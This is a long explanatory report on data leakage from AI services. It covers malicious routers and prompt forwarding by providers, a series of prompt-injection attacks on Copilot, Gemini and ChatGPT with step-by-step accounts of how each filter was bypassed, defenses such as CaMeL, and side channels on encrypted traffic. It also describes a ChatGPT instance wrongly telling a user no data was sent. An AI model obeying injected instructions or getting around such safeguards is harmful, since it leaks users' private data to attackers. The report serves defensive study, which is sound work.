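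Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned. An agent that ran such a call would have run the router operator's code on its owner's machine. Some routers behaved normally until they had handled 50 requests or detected an agent working without supervision, so a short trial might have revealed nothing wrong. The 4% figure describes mostly obscure free services and should not be applied to large commercial routers.

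### Links opened despite privacy flags

The canaries also exposed a problem with privacy settings. A hosting company that offers a model with published weights can run it on its own machines, and then the developer receives nothing. It can also forward the request to the developer's cloud and resell the answer.

Dragos found prompts travelling this way from US hosting companies to a Chinese AI laboratory. The November post did not name the laboratory, but Moore later told Reuters it was MiniMax. The Standard published the Reuters report as *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*.

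From July to October, the laboratory's systems visited secret addresses contained in more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds, so the flag did not help. One reason may be that the flag affects where a router sends a request but does not control what happens after that. Cybernews quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". OpenRouter describes ZDR as a setting that sends prompts only to providers that do not store data, but this does not protect a prompt if one of those providers forwards it to somebody else.

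Moore told Reuters that the visits came repeatedly two to three days after the request, from an internet connection in Singapore. The delay means that somebody had kept the addresses, which would not have been necessary if software had simply opened a link while answering a question about it. The pattern appeared with several providers, but only when they forwarded requests to MiniMax's cloud, and not when other companies ran MiniMax's models independently. That is strong evidence that the leak was at MiniMax's end.

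One secret address that Dragos had sent through a US provider appeared 24 days later in a channel on Feishu, a workplace messaging service from the Chinese company ByteDance. Sentinel Assam's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* reports that three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. This looks like colleagues clicking on a link someone had just posted. Dragos also saw unusual activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but the evidence did not establish that anyone opened them from Russia.

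The visits to secret addresses appeared to stop on 22 October. Afterwards, Moore's team saw attempts to download private collections of code mentioned in its MiniMax requests. It is unclear who made these attempts or whether any succeeded.

MiniMax replied that its security system had collected and stored web links from messages that reached it through other service providers, and had automatically opened some of the links to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, that it had deleted the stored links, and that the activity had stopped. In the requests it examined, it found no evidence that customers' conversations or the model's answers had reached third parties.

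Automatic link checking would explain regular visits from a single connection. It fits less well with a delay of two or three days, because a check that late would not protect anyone in the conversation. An engineer looking into the scanner might have posted the Feishu link, but MiniMax did not address that incident or the attempted downloads in its statement. Even if the explanation is complete, MiniMax stored part of what customers had sent, including customers who had asked for no storage. That part can be the most sensitive, because many file-sharing services let anyone with the link open the document. If the clerk's prompt included a link to a patient's scan, a program that checked the link would have opened the scan as well.

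### What the companies said and did

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three inference providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offer of one model). Dragos had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter acted on the others as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and said that nobody had breached its own systems. Dragos's findings do not contradict that, but it is a narrow defence for a company whose service is choosing where to send prompts. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from OpenRouter's privacy policy in which the company says it neither controls nor is responsible for how models handle customers' inputs.

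OpenRouter is also adopting Dragos's canary tests to check where providers really send requests, and endpoints will have to pass validation to regain ZDR status. The tests should catch providers that forward prompts to a company that opens the links in them. They will be less effective against a careful thief who doesn't open the links.

The press disagrees about which providers OpenRouter removed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* writes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them, and does not link the removals to the disclosures that Together AI, Phala and Novita have posted. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* say that these are the three. Both draw on a report by BleepingComputer, and ENTER.CO also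 cites OpenRouter's announcement. The companies' own explanations, as ENTER.CO relays them, have little in common:

| Company | Cause it gave | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that was processing requests from OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
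| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's official service | 28 May to 11 November | MiniMax models |

Novita describes a mistake, not an intrusion. So even if ENTER.CO and IT之家 are right, the three providers OpenRouter removed are probably not the three hosts where Dragos found intruders. However, Phala's dates overlap with the thefts in late October, which suggests but does not prove that they were the same event.

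Deletion would have mattered most in Together AI's case. 一色 explains in *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ* that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts to test its software and kept them in a private online repository. While working on public code, an AI coding agent published a credential that opened the repository. An automatic scan caught the mistake and the company reversed it, but somebody had already copied the credential and downloaded the samples. The company has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts.

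Whoever took the samples searched them for credentials to other services and tested five that turned out to be decoys from a security company. The thief may also have tried real customers' keys. Any such attempt would appear in the records of the service the key belonged to, and Together AI would probably never hear of it. Together AI has not published how many customers the theft affected or how long the credential was available.

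Atlas Cloud, a US company that sells access to MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that customers' data would not be processed in China. It said that the planted links were opened only after it forwarded the prompts to MiniMax, and MiniMax's account agrees. Atlas Cloud has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers who used three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had submitted as exposed. The devices in Beijing and Shanghai showed that the data centre's location did not determine who could see the data.

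Moore advises running models on one's own machines where possible, or otherwise buying directly from a major provider. Customers who need a router should choose the providers behind it themselves and check that privacy settings really change where requests go. Moore also recommends planting canaries and using filters that remove passwords and keys before a prompt is sent. The filters suit programmers better than hospitals, because AWS keys have a recognisable format, unlike diagnoses. A leaked medical history also can't be cancelled and replaced as a stolen key can.

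### The 302.ai leak

In October 2026, a storage leak at 302.ai, a service that sells access to many companies' models, exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody has confirmed any malicious access.

The evidence about 302.ai is almost the reverse of Dragos's. Moore can prove that thieves read particular prompts and used what they found, but can only infer that they also took real customers' data. At 302.ai the amount of exposed data is known, but there is no evidence that a thief found it. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who reads a chat log for a patient's diagnosis or a company's plans, rather than for a password to try, may do nothing afterwards that anyone else could detect.

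## Prompt injection and the theft of data through assistants

Prompt injection lets an attacker steal data without breaking into a hosting company's machines. The attacker writes instructions into something the victim's assistant will read, such as an e-mail or a calendar invitation. The assistant then uses the victim's permissions to find the data and send it out. Running the model on a hospital's own computer does not prevent this, because the attack arrives in the content the assistant reads, not through the provider.

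### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, distinguish two kinds of prompt injection by how the instructions reach the model. In direct injection, they come in the user's own input, while in indirect injection, an attacker places them in outside content that the model processes during a user's task. David C gives the example of a job applicant who has no access to the recruiter's system but hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

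A user who jailbreaks a model tries to make it break its developer's rules, as when a clerk talks a hospital's assistant into giving forbidden advice. In prompt injection, the attack comes through text the assistant processes, such as a stranger's letter that makes it forward the clerk's mailbox. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people now use "prompt injection" for jailbreaking as well. Willison, a software developer, coined the term in 2022 for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. Developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they take it to mean embarrassing answers, which look like the model vendor's problem.

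For data theft, who wrote the instructions matters more than where they enter, and the entry point does not always show who wrote them. Two of the attacks described below put the attacker's words into the box where the user normally types, one through a prepared link and the other through a prompt that the user copied from a website. Both are direct injections based on where the text enters, but the user is the victim.

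### Why SQL injection has a reliable fix

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Suppose a form on the hospital's website asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer into a database command. A visitor who types punctuation that ends the name early can add another command after it, and the database will run that too.

A parameterised query prevents this because the database works out the structure of the command, with an empty slot for the name, before it inserts the name as a value. The fix is reliable because the programmer does not have to guess what attackers might type.

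A language model has no separate slot for text that must be treated only as data. Developers mark where a document begins, but those marks are tokens like any others. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions inside a document, but this learned tendency can fail on wording unlike the training examples.

For this reason, David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is misleading and prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models inherently confusable and advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

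### Three conditions for theft

According to Willison, an injected instruction can lead to data theft only if the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out.

Suppose the clerk's assistant can search her mailbox and the patient files, summarise incoming letters, and send e-mail. A stranger sends the hospital a letter that looks like a referral but contains a hidden instruction to collect recent diagnoses and e-mail them to an outside address. All three conditions are met, so the theft can succeed.

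The hospital could remove the private data by letting the assistant open only the letter in front of it. The hidden line would still reach the model, but the assistant could leak only text the stranger wrote. The hospital could instead remove the untrusted content by giving the assistant only documents that hospital staff wrote, so the stranger's line would never reach the model. Or it could block the way out by preventing the assistant from sending e-mail, opening links or loading pictures. The model might still follow the hidden line and gather the diagnoses, but they would reach only the clerk's screen.

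Even then, the stranger could do damage without stealing data. A hidden line could make the assistant leave a drug allergy out of the summary. Each removal also makes the assistant less useful. A clerk whose job is to process outside letters has little use for an assistant that isn't allowed to read them. For a tool that only writes summaries, the ability to send data out is probably the easiest thing to give up.

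Removing any of the conditions for this kind of attack is difficult. Hospital staff quote patients' e-mails in their notes, so internal documents can contain text written by outsiders. Data can also leave by less obvious routes. Willison counts loading an image as one, because a web address can contain data, and requesting the image sends that data to whoever runs the server.

Users can also create this combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to assistants, encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A mail reader from one company and a web browser from another may be harmless on their own. Willison points to a tool for GitHub, the code-sharing site, that met all three conditions by itself: it could read messages that anyone can post, open private code, and publish changes. A vendor can fix its own product but cannot stop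 customers from assembling a dangerous set of tools.

### How four flaws let data out

Four attacks that security firms disclosed in 2025 and 2026 show how varied these routes are. Researchers demonstrated all four, and the vendors had fixed each flaw by the time the details appeared.

| Flaw | Entry point | Data in reach | Way out | Fix | Real-world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | An e-mail from outside | E-mails and files that the user could open | An automatically loaded image, relayed by a Microsoft service | May 2025 | None known, according to Microsoft |
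| Reprompt, in Copilot Personal | A link to Microsoft's own site | Personal details, recent files, past conversations | Copilot's requests to the attacker's server | January 2026 | None reported |
| Calendar flaw in Google Gemini | A calendar invitation | Private meetings | A new calendar event that the attacker could see | By January 2026 | None reported |
| Outbound channel in ChatGPT's code environment | A copied prompt, or a customised version of ChatGPT | Messages, uploaded files, the model's conclusions | Look-ups of internet names | February 2026 | Unknown |

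Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how three safeguards failed in turn. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking e-mail, which has no effect until Copilot retrieves it while answering a question from the employee. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as a business request to a human reader. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The employee's software loaded images in an answer automatically, so nobody had to click. Finally, the browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch material from other sites on request, and it delivered the data to the attacker.

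Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack, though the employee still has to use Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That is true at most in a narrow sense, since Willison lists similar findings against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and others going back to April 2023, and EchoLeak was itself a demonstration. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

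A year later, the security firm Varonis found a similar vulnerability, SearchLeak, in the same product, although Microsoft had fixed the earlier one in 2025. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that Microsoft neutralised dangerous content only after Copilot had finished writing an answer, but the browser displayed the answer and loaded its images while Copilot was still writing. As before, the browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of them, this time Microsoft's search engine Bing, would forward requests elsewhere. Microsoft again reported no evidence of malicious use.

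Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot in which a genuine Microsoft link filled in the prompt box and ran the attacker's text in the victim's logged-in session. Copilot's safeguard removed sensitive data from the addresses it opened, but only on the first request, so a repeated request got through. The attacker's server then answered each request with new instructions, so inspecting the original link could not reveal what it would steal. The theft continued after the victim closed the tab. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The Hacker News reports that business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

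Varonis's *CoSnitch* (2026) presents another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025 and it was patched about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. UNU also describes hidden text on web pages that could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. The instructions survived a password change, and users had to find and clear them by hand.

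Researchers at Miggo Security exploited a flaw in Gemini by putting instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. According to The Hacker News, when the victim asked Gemini about meetings on a given day, Gemini read the invitation along with everything else, wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new event, and gave the victim a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event. A filter on outgoing links would not have detected the attack, because it involved no suspicious web request and the data never had to leave the calendar.

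Google confirmed and fixed the problem. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports Miggo's explanation that filters missed the attack because any user might plausibly give the same instructions. Summarising a day's meetings and creating an event are both normal requests, and they were an attack here only because of their origin.

ChatGPT can run code in an isolated environment that OpenAI appeared to have cut off from the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that the environment could still look up domain names. A lookup sends the name to the server responsible for it, so a made-up name can carry a fragment of data to that server. The researchers could also use this channel to send commands into the environment.

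Check Point built a customised "personal doctor" version of ChatGPT to demonstrate the flaw. A user uploaded laboratory results, described some symptoms and received an assessment. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. When asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. A user can't rely on a model's account of where data goes, because the model can't see the network traffic around it. The demonstration also suggests that attackers may not need whole documents, since the model's conclusion is shorter and often more revealing. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and completed the fix on 20 February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* notes that it is unknown whether anyone had exploited it.

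No confirmed victim has emerged for any of the four flaws, but victims would seldom notice. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail, in which the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers and so might leave no trace on the victim's computer or company network. The researchers reported that it worked every time in repeated tests. Often only the vendor can look for such thefts. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite research that found injected instructions on public web pages, so people other than researchers are writing them, though it is not known how often this leads to theft.

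### Filters and trained resistance

Input filters inspect incoming text and block, mask or rewrite anything that looks like an injected instruction. Many are language models. They reduce the chance that an injection succeeds but cannot guarantee that every one will be stopped.

A filter that stops most attacks may not be enough against an attacker who can keep trying. Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 different e-mails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers who learn from their failures will do better. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their wording to the specific defence, have defeated many published filters.

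Filters are still useful for detecting attacks. David C expects most attackers to need several attempts and recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds. In the same post, David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways, and against any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection altogether.

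Developers also train models to put the developer's instructions before the user's and to give no authority to text in a document. Other methods work without further training and change only the prompt, by marking the document as untrusted or repeating the user's request after it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that these methods also give no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

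Models' trained resistance to prompt injection has nevertheless improved a great deal. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a standard test, to teams of agents. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack against each of five models. With no protection outside the models, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the rates were 1.5% and zero.

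Low figures can have causes other than resistance to attacks. Only 2.1% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but this small model completed just 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that it associated the well-known test with attacks. If so, its resistance may be different elsewhere. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading the zero as immunity, and cite a large exercise in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every leading model they tried.

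### Closing exits and asking the user

Ordinary software enforces limits on tools, so if the assistant has no e-mail tool, no wording can make it send an e-mail. David C considers such limits more important than keeping malicious text away from the model. He repeats a rule from a public discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, while the clerk's assistant reads a stranger's letter, it should have only the privileges that the hospital would give the stranger.

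The guarantee holds only for the routes out that the designer anticipated. Microsoft's approved list included services that relayed requests elsewhere. OpenAI blocked ordinary connections but left DNS lookups open. Miggo extracted data through Google Calendar, which no one had previously seen as a way for data to leave. The Hacker News also describes ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak that sent out stolen text one character at a time. It had ChatGPT open a prepared web address for each character, so no single address contained anything sensitive.

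Willison notes that most vendors have responded to reported attacks by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is quick and effective against the particular attack, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before, which helps explain why researchers could find SearchLeak a year after EchoLeak.

Another approach is to ask the user for approval. ChatGPT, for instance, does this before a customised version sends data to an outside service, showing the user the data and its destination. This protects the user if the request always appears, describes the action truthfully and gets proper attention, but each of these conditions can fail. Check Point's channel never triggered the request, because neither the model nor the software around it treated a name look-up as a transfer of data. In an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, the attacker exploits the user's trust in the confirmation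 message to get malicious code approved. The Hacker News reports that the attack affected Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

People also get tired of reviewing requests, so a clerk who approves a hundred harmless e-mails a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. Products are also moving towards fewer requests for approval. In 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This mode lets Claude Code do more without asking for permission. Willison takes the change as a sign that Anthropic is very confident in auto mode.

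### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a system design that reduces the harm when text misleads a model. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it builds on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM design. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to summarise the cardiologist's letter and send the summary to the family doctor named in it.

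1. A privileged model sees the clerk's request and a description of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program: open the letter, summarise it, find the doctor's address, send the summary there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the letter to a quarantined model that can read text but has no tools, and that model returns a summary and an address.
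3. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. The summary and the address both carry a tag showing that they came from the letter. These tags are the "capabilities" in the name.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The hospital might allow e-mail only to addresses in its directory of doctors and require the clerk's approval for any other.

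A hidden instruction to hand over the contents of the mailbox has no effect, because the program was complete before any model read the letter, and it contains no step that opens the mailbox. A hidden line that replaces the doctor's address with the attacker's is more dangerous. The quarantined model may extract the false address, and Willison's original design did not prevent this. CaMeL's interpreter would detect that the address came from the letter and is not in the directory, then stop and ask the user. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for verifying such policies in advance, notes that they can block some unsafe actions even if an attacker has corrupted the model's internal plan.

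CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define this to mean that the user's request and other trusted information fix a plan, and the assistant can make only the tool calls that plan allows. Untrusted text can determine which branch of the plan the system follows, but cannot add a branch. How well CaMeL protects the data itself depends on its policies, so a hospital with careless policies gets much less protection. Neither the fixed plan nor the policies guarantee an accurate summary, because a hidden line of text can still make the quarantined model leave out a patient's allergy.

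The design also benefits privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a small model on the hospital's own server might do it. The privileged model could then run at a cloud provider, which would see the clerk's request but not the letter.

### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner has to include branches for events such as a cookie notice, and an attacker can influence which branch the agent takes. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent followed its own plan to the attacker's website. They call this branch steering. Policies help little here, because the same click can close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers also tested cross-checks against the page's underlying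 code and against another model, and developed attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each.

CaMeL can fail in a different way when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, one that read a database, and one that sent messages. They asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to send it to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in that request as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

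The paper calls this boundary laundering. It proves that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source has this weakness, however well CaMeL protects each agent. The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for data that the receiving agent's planner cannot see. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. This comes close to the separation of commands and data in a parameterised query, but it is enforced outside the model.

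The percentages below show how often attacks succeeded in their adapted version of AgentDojo:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When each agent used CaMeL, every attack that still worked relied on boundary laundering. The zeros in the last column are more reliable than GPT-5.5's zero in the first. The statistical margin is the same, but the structure of multi-CaMeL also prevents injected text from adding an action. All these tests ran without data policies, so the table doesn't show how well policies prevent an attacker from changing an address within an otherwise valid plan.

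### What the protection costs

Using CaMeL in each agent also lowered the success rate on 112 industrial tasks from the AssetOpsBench test by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to an unprotected system's. A loss of 21.6 points seems too large to call comparable, though it was measured on different tasks and with teams of agents. Much of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's planner has to write its program before seeing a tool's output, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and then decide how to read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description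 of the output format to every tool before CaMeL performed reasonably.

Protecting agents that use a screen requires longer plans and reduces performance more. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo, because the planner had to anticipate so many possible screens. Their system kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. An office might accept a 13-point loss on a narrow job with confidential files, but it probably wouldn't accept an assistant that keeps little more than half of its performance.

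### Can anyone solve it?

According to David C, the National Cyber Security Centre holds that organisations should treat prompt injection as a permanent risk and limit the damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. David C also warns that companies now adding language models to most of their applications could cause a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of them had protected.

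Google DeepMind's researchers are more hopeful about systems than about models. In the passages Willison quotes from their paper, they offer strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft but say that prompt injection is not yet solved. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users may tire of approving exceptions. Anthropic's decision on auto mode suggests that the company considers the remaining risk acceptable for many programmers, not that it considers the problem solved. Willison knows of no reliable way to make a model itself obey one part of its input and ignore instructions in another, but he calls CaMeL the first credible defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues are another source of optimism, as they found that the drawbacks of protection tend to shrink as models improve.

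These positions conflict less than they seem to. David C doubts that anyone can make a model immune to prompt injection, and CaMeL is not designed to do so. David C even recommends the CaMeL paper as an example of good design. The disagreement is over how much useful work a system can do when it is designed on the assumption that its model will sometimes be fooled.

The hardest cases are tasks in which the user wants the assistant to follow instructions from outside. The cardiologist may use the letter to ask the hospital to book an ultrasound scan of the heart, and the clerk may want the assistant to carry out any request in it. A planner that never reads the letter cannot know what to book, but a forged letter can mislead a planner that does. Foerster and colleagues consider such tasks a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from reading.

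A hospital can avoid this problem by limiting what the assistant can do. It could let the assistant book only five common tests, and only for the patient named in the letter. The worst a forged letter could then cause is an unnecessary test. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that explicitly recommends this trade-off. Its designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. An assistant meant to handle any reasonable request in any incoming e-mail cannot work from such a short list, and nobody has yet shown how to protect it as well.

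## Leaks through encrypted traffic, shared caches and hardware

Prompt injection works only if an assistant reads the attacker's text. Other attackers learn about the patient's letter without seeing it or interacting with the hospital's assistant. They observe how quickly the model answers, how large the encrypted messages are, or how the processor behaves. Researchers call these sources of information side channels because the information does not come from the content.

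What leaks depends on where the observer is. Someone watching the network, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, an internet provider or a government that controls one, sees the size and timing of every encrypted message. A customer of the same model service sees only their own answers, but these may arrive faster because of something another customer, such as a hospital, sent. A program running on the same chip shares memory with the model and can measure how the model uses it.

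### Why encryption hides words but not lengths

TLS hides what a message contains, but it normally adds only a small constant amount of data:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

If the server sent the clerk's summary all at once, an eavesdropper would learn its approximate length and little else. Streaming reveals much more, because each token may travel in its own message. The eavesdropper records the size of each packet and subtracts the constant overhead.

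Suppose the overhead is 85 bytes and the eavesdropper sees packets of 88, 90 and 86 bytes. The tokens are then 3, 5 and 1 characters long. Tokens often include the space before a word, so the text could be "Her scan." or "His knee." Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token. In that case, the eavesdropper only has to subtract each packet's size from the next to get the length of the new token.

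Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that token lengths can be enough to recover sentences. This is difficult because many sentences fit the same lengths. English has about 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so a sentence missing one of each has nearly 800,000 possible completions. The researchers trained one language model to guess the opening sentence from a sequence of lengths and another to continue from the sentences already guessed. They also trained on sample answers from the assistant they were attacking, since assistants tend to reuse stock phrases.

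One attack on encrypted traffic accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%. It doesn't recover prompts, but an answer often repeats the question. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude were among the vulnerable services at the time. Cloudflare, which also runs models for customers, responded by adding text of random length to each message.

The timing of responses also leaks information. To save time, many servers predict several tokens ahead and have the model check them together, so predictable text arrives in bursts. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstract of a study in which Carlini and Nasr used these variations in timing to identify a conversation's topic with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only tell specific messages apart or infer the user's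 language.

### Whisper Leak

A server that packs several tokens into each packet hides the length of each token. Deciding whether a conversation is about one chosen topic is an easier task that might still be possible. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried this with the legality of money laundering as the topic.

They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora and added stray spaces to make every request unique, so that caching could not distort the results. For each answer, they recorded only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time gaps between them. They then trained three kinds of classifier on these sequences: a set of decision trees, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, and a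 small language model adapted to take sizes and gaps as input as if they were words. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for random guessing. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text says 17 models were above 98%, but its table shows only 13.) Classifiers usually needed only message sizes. Google's Gemini models leaked less, with scores of 82 to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models less still, with scores of 71 to 78%.

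The researchers then estimated how well the classifier would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that it would find up to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. For eight of those models, the projected precision stayed at 100% even when the classifier had to find half of the target conversations.

### Rare topics and false alarms

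A detector can do very well in a balanced test and still be nearly useless for finding something rare. Suppose an internet provider watches a million chats, 100 of which are about the target topic, and its detector finds 50 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.01% of the other 999,900 chats, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only about a third of the flagged chats are about the topic. If it wrongly flags only 0.001%, it raises about 10 false alarms, and that share rises to about 83%.

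| Wrongly flagged share of other chats | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | about 100 | about 33% |
| 0.001% | 50 | about 10 | about 83% |

The detector's usefulness therefore depends on a difference in false-alarm rate that a test with a few thousand chats cannot measure. The published numbers in *Whisper Leak*, including the 100% precision figures, are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of those collected. In a test that small, a single false alarm lowers the projected precision at 50% recall from 100% to 10.5%, which is exactly the figure for four of the models. Zero false alarms in 2,340 questions is also compatible with a true rate of about 0.13%, at which precision would be about 4%. Showing that a detector wrongly flags no more than 0.001% of chats would require about 300,000 unrelated chats without a false alarm.

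Microsoft warns that the figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data. This evidence is too weak to support its plain-language summary that an agency could "reliably identify" people asking about sensitive topics. However, the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and a government could collect far more than the researchers did.

An attacker who already has a suspect also benefits from a higher base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 chats from a newspaper's office concern the topic, the detector with the 0.01% error rate would correctly flag about 50 of them and probably flag no others. Several flags on the same person would be much stronger evidence than one, unless a single habit of that person caused all the detector's mistakes.

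### Padding, batching and decoys

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix adds an "obfuscation" field containing random text of varying length to each streamed message. Microsoft copied this fix for the models it hosts, and Mistral adds a similar field. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

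The researchers tested padding and two alternatives on GPT-4o mini, chosen because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect:

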